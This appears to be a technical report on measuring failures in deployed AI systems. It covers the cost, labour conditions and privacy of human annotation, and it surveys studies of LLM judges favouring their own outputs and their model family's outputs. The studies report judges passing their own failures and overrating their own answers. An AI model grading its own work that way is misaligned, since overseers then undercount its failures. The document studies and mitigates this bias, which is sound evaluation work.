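None of these methods includes a list of failure types, but clients can define their own metrics. The shoe shop could create one called "refund policy" and tell annotators to give a thumbs down whenever a reply misstates the policy. AWS advises clients to define the important points on each scale.

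Bedrock reports every annotator's rating and leaves the client to resolve disagreements. If three people each rate the same 100 replies and 10% of the ratings are thumbs down, all three may have rejected the same ten replies, or 30 replies may each have received one thumbs down. The client has to open the file of individual ratings to find out which.

Some ratings may also be missing, because annotators can decline a task. If they tend to decline the most disturbing replies, the remaining ratings will make the model look safer than it is.

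A client without a suitable team can ask AWS to provide one. On its product page *Amazon Bedrock Evaluations*, which still advertised this option in August 2026, AWS promises to hire skilled evaluators and manage the whole workflow. The client describes the task, the expertise it needs and the approximate number of prompts. AWS staff then discuss the project and send a custom quote and timeline, according to *Evaluate, compare, and select the best foundation models for your use case*, which introduced the feature in 2023.

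### What AWS closed in 2026

AWS withdrew much of its other labelling business in 2026. It scheduled support for Ground Truth Plus to end on 30 June, according to a notice in AWS's *Accept or Reject Batches*. On 30 July it stopped taking new customers for the ordinary Ground Truth service, which lets clients run labelling jobs themselves. Existing customers can keep using it, but AWS plans no new features, according to its *Training data labeling using humans with Amazon SageMaker Ground Truth*. Amazon Augmented AI, which sends a model's uncertain predictions to people, stopped taking new customers the same day, according to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"*.

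Mechanical Turk closed permanently on 30 September. Its workers are no longer available through Ground Truth or Augmented AI either (Amazon Mechanical Turk, *FAQs*, 2026). Existing Ground Truth customers can still use private teams and outside vendors.

The notices don't list Bedrock's human evaluation among the affected services. However, AWS's *Manage a work team for human evaluations of models in Amazon Bedrock* explains that Bedrock keeps a client's own annotators in a private workforce that Ground Truth manages. A company new to AWS should confirm that it can still create a team before planning a job that depends on one.

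### Cost and turnaround

The cost of a label depends mostly on how long it takes and who provides it. Three research projects show the range.

The cheapest labels were in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), in which three undergraduates checked models' answers against known correct ones. Each gave 3,600 labels in about six hours, or one every six seconds, and received a $75 gift card, which is about two cents a label. The writing specialists in *RAVEL* received $10 for scoring nine texts, or about $1.11 a score. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), the lawyers produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise choices. The researchers valued the lawyers' time at $48,500, or nearly $16 a label, using hourly rates of $1,000 for the law-firm lawyers and $125 for the others.

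Medical labels can cost far more. *Metric Match* (2026) cites a rate of up to $500 an hour for oncologists, on tasks that sometimes take several hours, so a single label could cost over $1,000. A commercial provider would also have to charge for recruitment, management and checking.

A client that uses its own team on Bedrock pays $0.21 for each completed task, plus the cost of running the models, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock* price list. A task is one person's evaluation of one prompt and its replies. If three people rate each of 1,000 prompts, the fee is $630. At two minutes a task, the work takes 100 hours, which would add $3,000 in labor at $30 an hour.

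Human labelling quickly becomes unaffordable when failures are rare. At OpenAI's reported rate, finding about 100 cases of harassment would require labelling 180,000 turns. Even with one annotator per turn, this would cost $37,800 in Bedrock fees and $180,000 in wages, and would have to be split into 180 jobs.

A team of 50 could finish those 100 hours of labelling in an afternoon. Writing the rubric, running the pilot and settling disagreements usually take longer. AWS's *Subscribe to vendor workforces* suggests estimating time and cost from the number of workers a vendor lists and the hours they work, but this leaves out any time spent revising the guidelines.

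### Pay and working conditions

Crowd workers had little protection when a client or the platform made a mistake. Mechanical Turk tasks often paid only a few cents, and clients could reject finished work. *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (Kauffman, 2026) describes mass rejections, account suspensions caused by faulty algorithms, and bans on people who shared an internet address with a family member. Kauffman worked full-time on the platform and later became an organiser for a workers' group, so the account is an advocate's but draws on long experience. Workers had only about a month's notice that Mechanical Turk was closing.

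If a client rejects any submission that fails a hidden check, a careful worker can lose pay because the gold label is wrong. This affects the labels too, because workers who know the risk may try to guess the answer the client expects instead of reporting what they see.

Managed teams can offer better terms, depending on the provider. The company that worked on *StarFlow* paid its annotators more than fair market wages in their countries, according to the researchers, who hoped this would help keep skilled people on the project.

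AWS warns Bedrock clients that their annotators may see toxic or offensive material, and tells clients to train and notify the annotators beforehand. Annotators can take breaks or decline tasks.

### Access to private conversations

Production outputs come from real conversations, in which people mention their names, addresses, illnesses and debts. AWS barred clients from sending personal or confidential information to Mechanical Turk, and a job would fail unless the client declared that its data contained none. The rule therefore relied on clients checking their conversations properly.

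Other arrangements allow more sensitive data but still have limits. AWS's *Set up your workforce* recommends a private team for data that must stay inside the organisation. Ground Truth Plus, a managed service, did not support protected health information or payment-card data. The vendor with staff in India and Bhutan has all its employees sign non-disclosure agreements and says the data stays in the client's own cloud account. Such agreements restrict what annotators may repeat, but annotators still read the conversations.

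Removing personal details reduces the risk but can make replies harder to grade. If software deletes the shoe shop customer's order number, an annotator can't look up the order and see that the parcel never arrived. The shop could attach the relevant facts without the customer's name, or have its own staff label those conversations. It could also accept that annotators will miss some errors, but this would lower the measured failure rate even though the model hadn't improved.

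## Self-preference: when a judge favours its own answers

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs higher than their quality warrants. An output counts as the judge's own if the same model wrote it, even in a separate session and under different instructions. The judge has no record of writing it and usually isn't shown the author's name. Favouring other models from the same developer is a separate bias.

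A shop that uses the same model to run its customer-service assistant and to grade the replies is exposed to self-preference. Part of OpenAI's deployment simulation had the same exposure, because GPT-5 Thinking labelled the replies of several models, including its own. Self-preference raises a judge's win rate when it compares its own answers with a competitor's. It also makes the judge miss more of its own mistakes, so a company that uses it to count failures will measure too low a failure rate.

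### Why a high win rate proves little

A judge that usually picks its own answers may do so because they are better. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, had five models answer multiple-choice questions about long passages and then judge pairs of answers in which only one was correct. DeepSeek-V3 picked its own answer in 73% of its pairs. Its answer was correct in 66%, so only the seven-point difference needs another explanation.

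Random mistakes can inflate a low win rate, just as they inflate a low failure rate. They don't explain DeepSeek-V3's 66%, though, because they pull high win rates down towards 50%.

Researchers have tried to distinguish a judge's bias towards its own answers from real differences in quality. They have used tasks with checkable answers, trusted verdicts and pairs of equally good answers, and have compared different judges' verdicts on the same answer.

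### Checkable answers and trusted verdicts

Researchers can check answers to maths problems and programming tasks without asking a judge. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had eleven models answer questions in maths, general knowledge and programming, then compare their own answers with those of seven other models. Each model made every comparison twice, with the order of the answers reversed the second time. The researchers called a vote for the judge's own answer legitimate if only that answer was right, and harmful if only the other answer was right.

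harmful rate = pairs in which the judge picks its own wrong answer / pairs in which its answer is wrong and the other is right

Qwen2.5-72B compared its own answers to maths problems with another model's, in pairs where only one answer was right. When it picked its own answer, it was correct 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it still picked that answer 86% of the time. Both figures can hold because the model was rarely wrong. For example, a model might be right in 960 of 1,000 pairs and wrong in 40. If it picked its own answer in 930 of the 960 and 34 of the 40, about 96% of those picks would be correct, but it would have missed 34 of its 40 mistakes. A company looking for failures should care more about the 86%, because it is the share of the model's wrong answers that the model failed to catch.

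Most production outputs have no answer key. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, replaced the key with "gold judgments", which came from a majority vote of three models that took no other part in the comparison. This let them study open-ended tasks such as translation and following instructions. Their measure is the DBG score:

DBG score = share of pairs in which the judge picks its own answer − share in which the gold judgment picks it

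If the judge picks its own answer in 70% of pairs and the gold judgment favours the judge's answer in 60%, the DBG score is +10 points. The score is only as accurate as the gold judgments, and opposite errors can cancel out. Suppose a judge's answers are better in 60 of 100 pairs. If it wrongly rejects 12 of those 60 and wrongly picks its own answer in 12 of the other 40, it still picks its own answer in 60 pairs, so its DBG score is zero.

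### Pairs of equal quality

An unbiased judge should not consistently choose its own answer over an equally good one. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 20 models to 100 everyday requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10. The researchers treated answers within 0.25 points of each other as equal.

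Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models, in both orders. A pair counted as a win for the judge only if the judge picked its own answer both times. The baseline was how often the same judge picked a designated answer both times when other models had written both answers. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%, for a self-preference score of +31 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own in 19%, against a baseline of 42%, for a score of −23. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three were close to neutral.

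A score near zero doesn't always mean a judge is fair. Llama-3.2-3B scored almost exactly zero, but it did no better than chance at spotting the better answer when the two answers were at least 2.5 points apart. It almost never picked the same answer in both orders, so it could rarely show a preference for any author.

Scoring the answers cost only $77.81, but the method relies on the two scoring models. When three human experts grouped answers by quality, concentrating on close cases, their groupings matched the automated ones for about 80% of pairs. Yang and colleagues also argue that subtracting the baseline removes general preferences, such as one for long answers, but this seems too strong. In each baseline pair, one answer's gain is the other's loss, so the average mainly reflects how often the judge gives the same verdict in both orders. A judge that prefers bullet points and uses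 them in its own answers would still appear to favour itself.

### One answer, eight judges

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) compared how different judges graded the same answer. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 real questions that American physicians had submitted to a medical search service. Each model then judged all eight answers to each question, presented in random order and without names. It scored each answer from 0 to 5 on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness, and then ranked the answers from best to worst.

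This made 4,960 judgments. A second experiment with simulated consultations added 6,400, and two checks added 800 and 1,600, for a total of 13,760. The main measure is

Answer Rank Bias = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the answer's own judge

Suppose the seven other judges rank an answer 3rd, 3rd, 4th, 4th, 4th, 5th and 5th, and the model that wrote it ranks it 2nd. The other judges' average is 4, so the bias is 4 − 2 = +2 positions. If all eight judges rank an answer first, the bias is 0, even though the model that wrote it has a 100% win rate under its own ranking.

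On average, judges ranked their own answers 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.18 to 1.26. All eight judges showed the bias. The table's two columns of average ranks are calculated from the win rates and rank biases that Ansari and colleagues report.

| Judge | Its rank for its own answers | Other judges' rank for them | Answer Rank Bias | Own score minus others' score (0–5 scale) |
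|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | +2.22 | −0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | +1.24 | +0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 | +0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | +0.68 | +0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | +0.65 | −0.09 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 | 0.00 |

Measuring self-preference by win rate would have given very different results. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of competing answers, but the other judges also ranked them highly, at about 2 on average. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answers above only 18.8% of competing answers, yet still placed them slightly higher than the other judges did. Opus's bias of 0.97 looks moderate but is close to the maximum, because answers ranked about second can rise only one place.

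Scores can also be misleading. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower scores than the other judges gave them, yet it ranked them close to the top. Terra probably scores strictly in general, so a company that looked only at the scores might wrongly conclude that it is especially strict with its own answers.

No physicians have yet confirmed which rankings were right, but the average bias can be calculated without their verdict. Every ranking has the same eight places, so a judge that puts its own answer too high must push the other seven down by the same total. Whatever the correct order, the judges therefore placed their own answers about 1.07 positions too high on average (seven eighths of 1.22). The rankings don't show which judges were wrong; GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, could be right about its own answers and the other seven judges wrong.

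The researchers first removed the five criteria for 100 of the questions and asked judges only for an overall ranking. The bias was 1.26 positions, about the same as before. They then labelled every answer to 200 questions with its model's name. The bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15, whereas it should have grown if judges were deliberately promoting their own work. Labels may have other effects in other settings, since *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that they bias judges in both directions. But in the medical test, judges favoured their own answers even when the names were hidden.

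Self-preference was smaller in the simulated consultations. Each model played the clinician in 200 cases, with a model from outside the study as the patient, and the judges ranked the conversations after two, four, six and eight turns. The average bias was between 0.53 and 0.62 positions, with no clear trend as the conversations grew longer. Qwen 3.5 122B's conversations had the best average rank after two turns and the worst after eight, and the win rate it gave itself fell from 73% to 30%. At every length, it still ranked its own conversations higher than the other judges did.

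In the experiment, each model wrote one answer per question and each judge ranked it once, so the results don't show how much the answers or rankings would vary if repeated. The seven other judges include one from the same developer as the model being graded. If that judge favours the model's answers, the measured bias is too small.

### Judges that cannot answer the question themselves

A judge that can't answer a question correctly may also fail to recognise a correct answer from another model. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) argues that this explains much reported self-preference. Studies that count a judge's votes for its own wrong answers only include questions the judge got wrong, and it may grade answers to those questions badly no matter who wrote them.

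To test this, the researchers took pairs in which the judge's own answer had lost to a better one. They replaced the judge's answer with a losing answer from another model and asked the judge to choose again. Only the extra support for its own answer counts as self-preference:

self-preference = probability of picking its own worse answer − probability of picking another model's worse answer

On the reading questions that Mahbub and Feng used, Llama 3.1 8B showed no self-preference. It gave its own wrong answers an average probability of about 34%, compared with about 41% for other models' wrong answers. On general-knowledge questions, Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong answers a probability of 65%, compared with 42% for other models', and poor judgment does not explain this 23-point gap.

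Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies in this way, using 37,448 comparisons. Only 51% of the earlier results remained statistically significant. They also report that poor judgment accounts for 89.6% of measured self-preference on average, although in the abstract they use the same number to describe the results that remained significant. The average is also hard to interpret because a judge that favours other models' wrong answers over its own counts as a reduction of more than 100%.

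The bias that remained was often in the larger models. On open-ended instructions, the extra support for their own answers was about zero for Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, 5 points at 7 billion and 12 points at 32 billion. A company would normally choose a strong model as its judge, so the 51% figure is less reassuring than it seems. The models in these tests are also much older than those available in late 2026.

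The objection applies directly to the harmful rate and the DBG score, because neither measures how the judge treats another model's bad answers. It is weaker against the equal-quality comparisons, where a judge that guessed would get the same result whether or not the pair included its own answers.

The medical study lies somewhere in between. A mistaken belief could explain why GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers near the top when the other judges put them in the middle, but guessing can't. If a model has learned something false about a drug, it may repeat the error in its answer and then miss it when judging. It would overrate every answer containing that error, including its own. The other judges might not, and the difference would look like self-preference. Ignorance probably isn't the whole explanation, though, because it should affect the weakest models most. The two Qwen models' answers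 ranked lowest and had the most room to rise, yet both models had below-average biases.

The distinction makes little difference to a failure count, since the judge misses the failure either way. It matters when choosing a remedy, because hiding who wrote an answer can't help a judge that shares the answer's mistake.

### Rubrics and reasoning

A rubric made of separate pass-or-fail criteria leaves less room for taste than an overall verdict. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether it also prevents self-preference. They had twelve models apply such criteria to their own and one another's outputs. Software could check the correct verdict on two of the three sets of tasks. One set involved simple instructions, such as avoiding commas, and the other asked whether a program would pass a given test. For each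 judge, the researchers calculated

self-preference ratio = share of its own failures that it passes / share of unrelated models' failures that it passes

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. A judge that is equally lenient to everyone also gets a 1.

On the simple instructions, eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but only two were clearly so after allowing for chance. On the programming tasks, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own failures as those of unrelated models. It can't have passed more than 100% of its own failures, so it passed at most 5% of the others'. Its verdicts were still right 97% of the time.

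GPT-5's failures might have been subtler than those of weaker models. To account for this, Pombal and colleagues grouped programs by how often the twelve judges made mistakes about them. GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in every group that contained GPT-5 failures. For another OpenAI model, GPT-oss-120B, the ratio fell from 6.0 overall to 1.1 among the hardest programs, so difficulty seems to matter more for some judges than others.

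The third set of tasks, HealthBench, is closer to production. It has 5,000 health conversations and human-written criteria, some of them subjective. Measured against a majority vote of five models, GPT-5 favoured its own answers over other models' by between four and five points out of 100. Gemma 3 4B favoured its own by 11 points. The two Llama judges graded their own failures more strictly than other models' failures.

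On the simple instructions, self-preference was much weaker when judges checked one output against a rubric of pass-or-fail criteria than when they chose between two outputs. Asking for a single overall score worked about as well as the rubric. On HealthBench, self-preference was stronger for criteria about communication and emergency referrals than for those about accuracy, and stronger for criteria that describe a fault than for those that describe a merit. The shoe shop would probably see less self-preference with "states that refunds can take fourteen days after the parcel reaches the warehouse" than with "communicates poorly about refunds".

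This fits the medical study, where removing the rubric made no difference. That rubric covered broad qualities such as clinical utility, and scoring these leaves nearly as much room for taste as ranking answers overall.

Yang and colleagues broke up pairwise choices in a similar way. The judge picked the better answer on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity in turn, and the majority of the five choices decided the winner. This cut self-preference by an average of 31.5% in four strongly biased judges. The reduction for LongCat-Flash-Chat was 70%, so the other three improved much less.

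Evidence is mixed on whether reasoning reduces self-preference. Chen and colleagues found that judges picked their own wrong answers less often when they wrote out their reasoning before the verdict, and that models trained to reason at length did so least. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their control, the benefit was inconsistent, and some Qwen models became more biased. Pombal and colleagues found that setting Claude Sonnet 4.5 to reason raised its accuracy on simple instructions from 84% to 92%, but also raised its self-preference ratio from about 1.0 to 1.6.

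The ratio can rise even when fewer bad outputs get through. Suppose a judge without reasoning passes 20% of failures, both its own and other models'. With reasoning, it passes 8% of its own and 5% of the others'. The ratio has risen from 1 to 1.6, but the judge now catches 92% of its own failures instead of 80%. Reasoning would then make a count of one model's failures more accurate but a comparison between models less fair.

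### Recognition and familiarity

One proposed cause is that judges recognise their own writing. Mahbub and Feng gave judges pairs of answers in which the judge's own answer was wrong and asked, in a separate session, which answer the judge had written. Judges were more likely to favour the wrong answers that they identified as their own, with a correlation of 0.63. Pombal and colleagues found a similar pattern in programming. Among nine judges with downloadable weights, the self-preference ratio was 1.88 for the judge's outputs that it identified as its own and 0.72 for those it did not.

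These results don't establish that recognising an answer as its own causes a judge to favour it. A model asked whether it wrote an answer may answer yes because it agrees with the content, and the same agreement could produce the favourable verdict. The medical study is also evidence against a simple version of the theory, since telling judges exactly which answers were theirs did not increase the bias.

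Familiarity is another candidate. A language model gives a probability to each possible next word, or part of a word, in a text. Perplexity summarises how predictable the whole text was to the model:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of the words)

Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a model. It is 2 if the model gives every word a probability of one half, and 10 if it gives every word a probability of one tenth. A model usually picks words it gives high probabilities, so its own outputs tend to have low perplexity when it reads them back. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri reported in 2024 that judges rate low-perplexity text more highly than people do. If this fully explained self-preference, a judge would favour any text in a familiar style, and would favour its own outputs only because they are the most familiar.

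Pombal and colleagues tested whether familiarity explains self-preference by comparing judges' own outputs with other outputs of similar perplexity. If familiarity explained all of it, the self-preference ratio would fall to 1. Among the most predictable quarter of outputs, the ratio was 1.48 for programming and 1.03 for health conversations. Familiarity therefore does not fully explain self-preference in programming, and little self-preference remained in the health conversations. The test required access to the models' probabilities, so it could not include GPT-5, which had the largest programming ratio.

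The effects of style and shared opinions are hard to separate because a model's own answers usually match both its style and its opinions. Mahbub and Feng separated them by swapping the explanations between two answers to a reading question. The judge then saw its original choice with a competitor's explanation, and the competitor's correct choice with the judge's own explanation. The three stronger models became more likely to choose the competitor's option, so for them familiar writing could outweigh agreement with their original choice.

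### Disguising the author

If judges respond to signs of their own style, changing the style should reduce the bias. Mahbub and Feng had another model replace two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. Judges then recognised their own answers less often and made fewer mistakes when their own answer was wrong.

Two results suggest that the swaps did not work by making the answers worse. Judges that had written neither answer changed their verdicts much less when shown the same altered pairs. In a separate study of 500 examples, people rated the original and altered answers as equally good. Small changes to the style of computer code that left its behaviour the same also reduced self-preference.

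Disguising the answers more thoroughly had the opposite effect. When the researchers had each judge paraphrase the competitor's answer, so that both answers would sound like the judge, self-recognition and self-preference both increased. With the difference in style gone, the judges seem to have relied on which answer matched their own assessment of what was correct. Removing that influence would mean having a judge ignore this assessment, which it needs in order to grade at all.

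Disguising an answer also creates a problem in production, because the judge no longer grades exactly what the customer read. For the shoe shop, replacing "issue" with "deliver" in a sentence about refunds could make a correct statement of the policy wrong.

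## Same-family and third-party judges

A company worried about self-preference can have a different model do the grading. The easiest choice is a sibling, another model from the same developer, but this only solves the problem if the sibling has no family preference, meaning a tendency to favour outputs of other models from its own developer or model line. The alternative is a third-party judge, which comes from a different model family than the model being graded.

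### Switching to a sibling

In the medical study described earlier, Ansari and colleagues used two judges from each of four developers. They found that judges ranked their own family's two answers 1.27 places higher, on average, than judges from other families did. In half of the same-family rankings, a model was ranking its own answer, and the researchers caution that the figure can't separate family preference from self-preference.

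The family figure, combined with the study's other results, suggests that models favored both their own answers and their siblings'. Models ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. If siblings had been neutral, averaging in their verdicts would have cut the family figure to about 0.6. It was 1.27, so siblings must have ranked each other's answers more than one place higher than outsiders did. In this study, switching to a sibling judge would therefore have removed little of the bias.

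Other "same-family" figures need the same scrutiny. In *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026), three judges labeled replies to prompts involving risks to children. After adjustment for each judge's strictness and each model's failure rate, the odds of a judge calling a reply unacceptable were about 30% lower when the reply came from its own family. But the only model from each judge's family in that analysis was the judge itself, so the result is evidence of self-preference and doesn't show whether judges favor other models in their family.

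### Four families and 9,312 judgments

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) measured family preference using judges that never graded their own outputs. They tested four families of models with downloadable weights (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). For each of 194 prompts, the four families' answers formed six pairs. A judge from each family compared every pair in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments.

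Each pair of answers is worth one point. An answer gets the whole point if the judge picks it in both orders. If the pick changes with the order, as it did for 55.4% of pairs, each answer gets half. A judge's support for a family is the family's average score per pair it appears in. Each prompt has six pairs, worth six points in total, and each family appears in three of those pairs, so a judge's support for the four families always sums to 6 / 3 = 2.

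A simple way to measure family preference is to compare a judge's support for its own family with its average support for the other three. In a table with a row for each judge and a column for each family of answers, this comparison runs along the row. By this measure, the Qwen judge looks heavily biased and the Yi judge looks fair. The Qwen judge gave Qwen answers 0.620 and the other families an average of 0.460, for a row-wise score of 0.160. The Yi judge gave Yi answers 0.497 and the others an average of 0.501, for a score of −0.004.

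But Qwen's answers may simply have been better. To separate quality from favouritism, Awuni and colleagues split support into parts:

support = 0.5 + strength + extra

Strength is how far a family's average support from all four judges is above or below 0.5. Extra is what a particular judge adds to or subtracts from that. When a judge's support for its own family is 0.5 + strength + extra, the other families' average in its row must be 0.5 − (strength + extra) / 3, because the row sums to 2. Subtracting gives

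row-wise score = 4/3 × (strength + extra)

A family with strong answers therefore gets a high score even if its judge is fair.

The solution is to stay in one column and compare judges on the same family's answers. The extras in a column sum to zero, so the other three judges' average support is 0.5 + strength − extra / 3. Strength now appears on both sides and cancels out:

column-wise lift = 4/3 × extra

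The other three judges gave Qwen's answers an average of 0.544, so Qwen's lift is 0.620 − 0.544 = 0.076. For Yi, the other three judges' average was 0.421, so its lift is also 0.497 − 0.421 = 0.076. Qwen's row-wise score had been 0.084 higher than its lift because its answers were stronger, and Yi's had been 0.080 lower because its answers were weaker.

| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Row-wise score | Corrected lift |
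|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.160 | 0.076 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.057 | 0.084 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.056 | 0.034 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | −0.004 | 0.076 |

Small mismatches in the table come from rounding. The average lift is 6.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 8.4. The row-wise scores have the same average because the four strengths sum to zero. In a panel like this one, comparing along rows therefore doesn't create a false overall family preference, but it attributes the preference to the wrong judges.

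The same mistake can make a biased judge look harsh. *Re-Search* (2026) used three judges to score models in a questioning game about research ideas. The Qwen judge ranked its own family last but rated it higher than the other two judges did.

### Whether the extra support is deserved

A lift shows that judges disagree but not which of them is right. The total is fixed, though, as with the medical rankings, so the judges can't all be right to favour their own families. The families' true support must average 0.5, but their own judges gave them an average of 0.551, about five points too high.

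Awuni and colleagues also checked quality against human labels. Three language researchers labelled 400 pairs without knowing which models had written the answers. The team excluded one researcher under criteria set in advance, and the other two agreed on 266 pairs, with a kappa of 0.48. On the 248 pairs that could be matched to verdicts from all four judges, adjusting for the human labels changed the estimated family preference from 0.370 to 0.382.

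This is weak confirmation because the design made the result almost inevitable. All four judges graded every pair, so the same-family verdicts covered the same mix of good and bad answers as the rest, and adjusting for quality could make almost no difference. A more informative test would take the pairs on which a judge favors its own family and the other three judges disagree, and check which verdict matches the human labels.

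Familiarity is a better candidate explanation because it differs from judge to judge. Answers from a judge's own family were more predictable to that judge, with a perplexity of about 2 versus about 4 for other answers. When the researchers added this predictability to their statistical model, the estimate of family preference fell 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116.

These results do not establish that familiarity causes 61% of family preference. In this type of model, adding a variable can by itself change an estimate. Something else, including real quality, could also make an answer both more predictable and more appealing. The researchers measured predictability only on the first 400 characters of each answer. Testing whether familiarity is the cause would require changing how predictable an answer is while keeping its quality the same.

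The lift was positive in all 72 ways of analysing the data, but its size ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points. Removing the Qwen judge cut the lift from 6.7 points to 3.7. The lift was 3.9 points on WildBench, a collection of difficult requests from real users, and 7.7 on the two other test sets. WildBench is the closest of the three to production traffic, so 6.7 may be too high for a company grading its own conversations. Even 3.9 points would matter in a close contest. Neighbouring models in the top ten of the AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard were typically 1.09 points apart, although its win rates are not the same measure as the lift.

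### Where the effect is small or absent

In a pairwise choice, a judge can favour one answer only at the other's expense, but a judge that assigns scores can score every answer highly. Checking for favouritism in scores therefore requires comparing judges on more than one family's answers. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) made this comparison in a study of AI agents that explain how language models work internally. The Gemini judge scored the Gemini agent's descriptions at 0.67, while the GPT-5.4 judge gave them 0.60. The gap was wider for the GPT-5.4 agent's descriptions, which the Gemini judge scored at 0.58 and the GPT-5.4 judge at 0.48, so the Gemini judge's higher scores were not limited to its own family. On a separate accuracy measure, each judge did score its own family higher than the other judge did, so the study found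 no consistent pattern.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, dealt with generosity and quality together by using human scores. Three trained annotators rated each of 5,364 answers from nine models, and the same nine models acted as judges. In simplified form, the researchers fitted

judge's score = judge's usual level + slope × human score + own-answer bonus + family bonus

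The slope allows a judge's scores to respond more or less strongly to quality than people's scores do. The family bonus applies only to other models in the judge's family, so it doesn't include self-preference. GPT and Claude judges gave these models a positive bonus, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. The biases were small, but so were the differences between models. Most scores fell between 0.90 and 1, and a gap of 0.02 between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would be about the size of the self-preference the study found. The estimates also assume that people and judges share any general preference for length or style. If they don't, the bonuses may include the judge's own preference.

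Two studies from September 2026 found little or no favouritism. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* compared judges on the same family's outputs, as Awuni and colleagues did, and found small effects. Its Qwen judge was 2.78 points less favourable to Qwen outputs than the other judges were. *AURA-Eval*, a test of whether AI agents act safely, used a panel of judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The researchers took 250 samples for each of four models from those developers and replaced the judge from the model's own developer with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The share of samples labelled safe fell by 0.4 to 2.0 points, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

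That is encouraging for anyone using a mixed panel, but two of the three judges stayed the same in each comparison, which limited how much the combined label could change. With a single judge, nothing would dilute any bias. Only one of the four models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was judged by another model from its family rather than by itself, and its safe rate fell by 0.4 points.

Overall, the evidence gives reason to expect judges to show some preference for outputs from their own model family. The size of that preference varies by judge and task, so a company can't correct its results by subtracting a figure from someone else's study.

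### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a model from a different developer if that model was trained on text from a model related to the judge. Many developers train on model-written text because it costs less than paying people to write it. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives the resulting bias its name. The new model, called the student, picks up habits of style and format from the model that wrote its training data, and a judge related to that model rewards them.

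Suppose the shoe shop builds its assistant on a Mistral model, trains it on sample replies written by GPT-4o, and then uses GPT-4o as the judge. The judge is now grading imitations of its own writing, even though it is nominally a third party because Mistral and OpenAI are separate companies.

Li and colleagues reproduced this arrangement. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained a separate copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers, then did the same with Qwen 2.5 14B. They started from versions not yet trained to follow instructions, to avoid behavior acquired from other models. The three original models then judged the trained copies against one another in pairs.

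The measure compares judges on the same student, so a better student doesn't raise the score by itself. For each student in a pair, the researchers calculated

excess = (win rate from its related judge − average win rate from both judges) / average win rate from both judges

and averaged the excess for the two students. If GPT-4o gives its own student a win rate of 62% and Gemini gives that student 38%, the average is 50% and the excess is 24%. For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6%, which is close to this example.

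The researchers then changed how closely the judges were related to the models that wrote the training data.

| Relationship | How the test worked | Leakage score |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash judged their own students | 23.6% |
| One generation removed | The same judges graded students of their students | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same series | GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged instead | 8.9% |
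| Same family, older series | GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro judged instead | 2.8% |

The bias hardly weakened when it passed through an extra generation of student models. This is a problem for a company trying to trace a model's history, because the developer of a downloadable model may not know where all of its training text came from. The lower score in the last row may partly reflect the weakness of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro as judges. Random mistakes pull win rates towards 50%, which would lower the score even if the underlying preference were just as strong.

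Leakage grew with the share of training data that came from the related model, with no clear threshold below which it disappeared. It also depended on the training method. The leakage score fell to 5.2% when the related models only chose between pairs of answers and the student learned from those choices. Putting a few of the related model's answers in the prompt, without training, produced no leakage.

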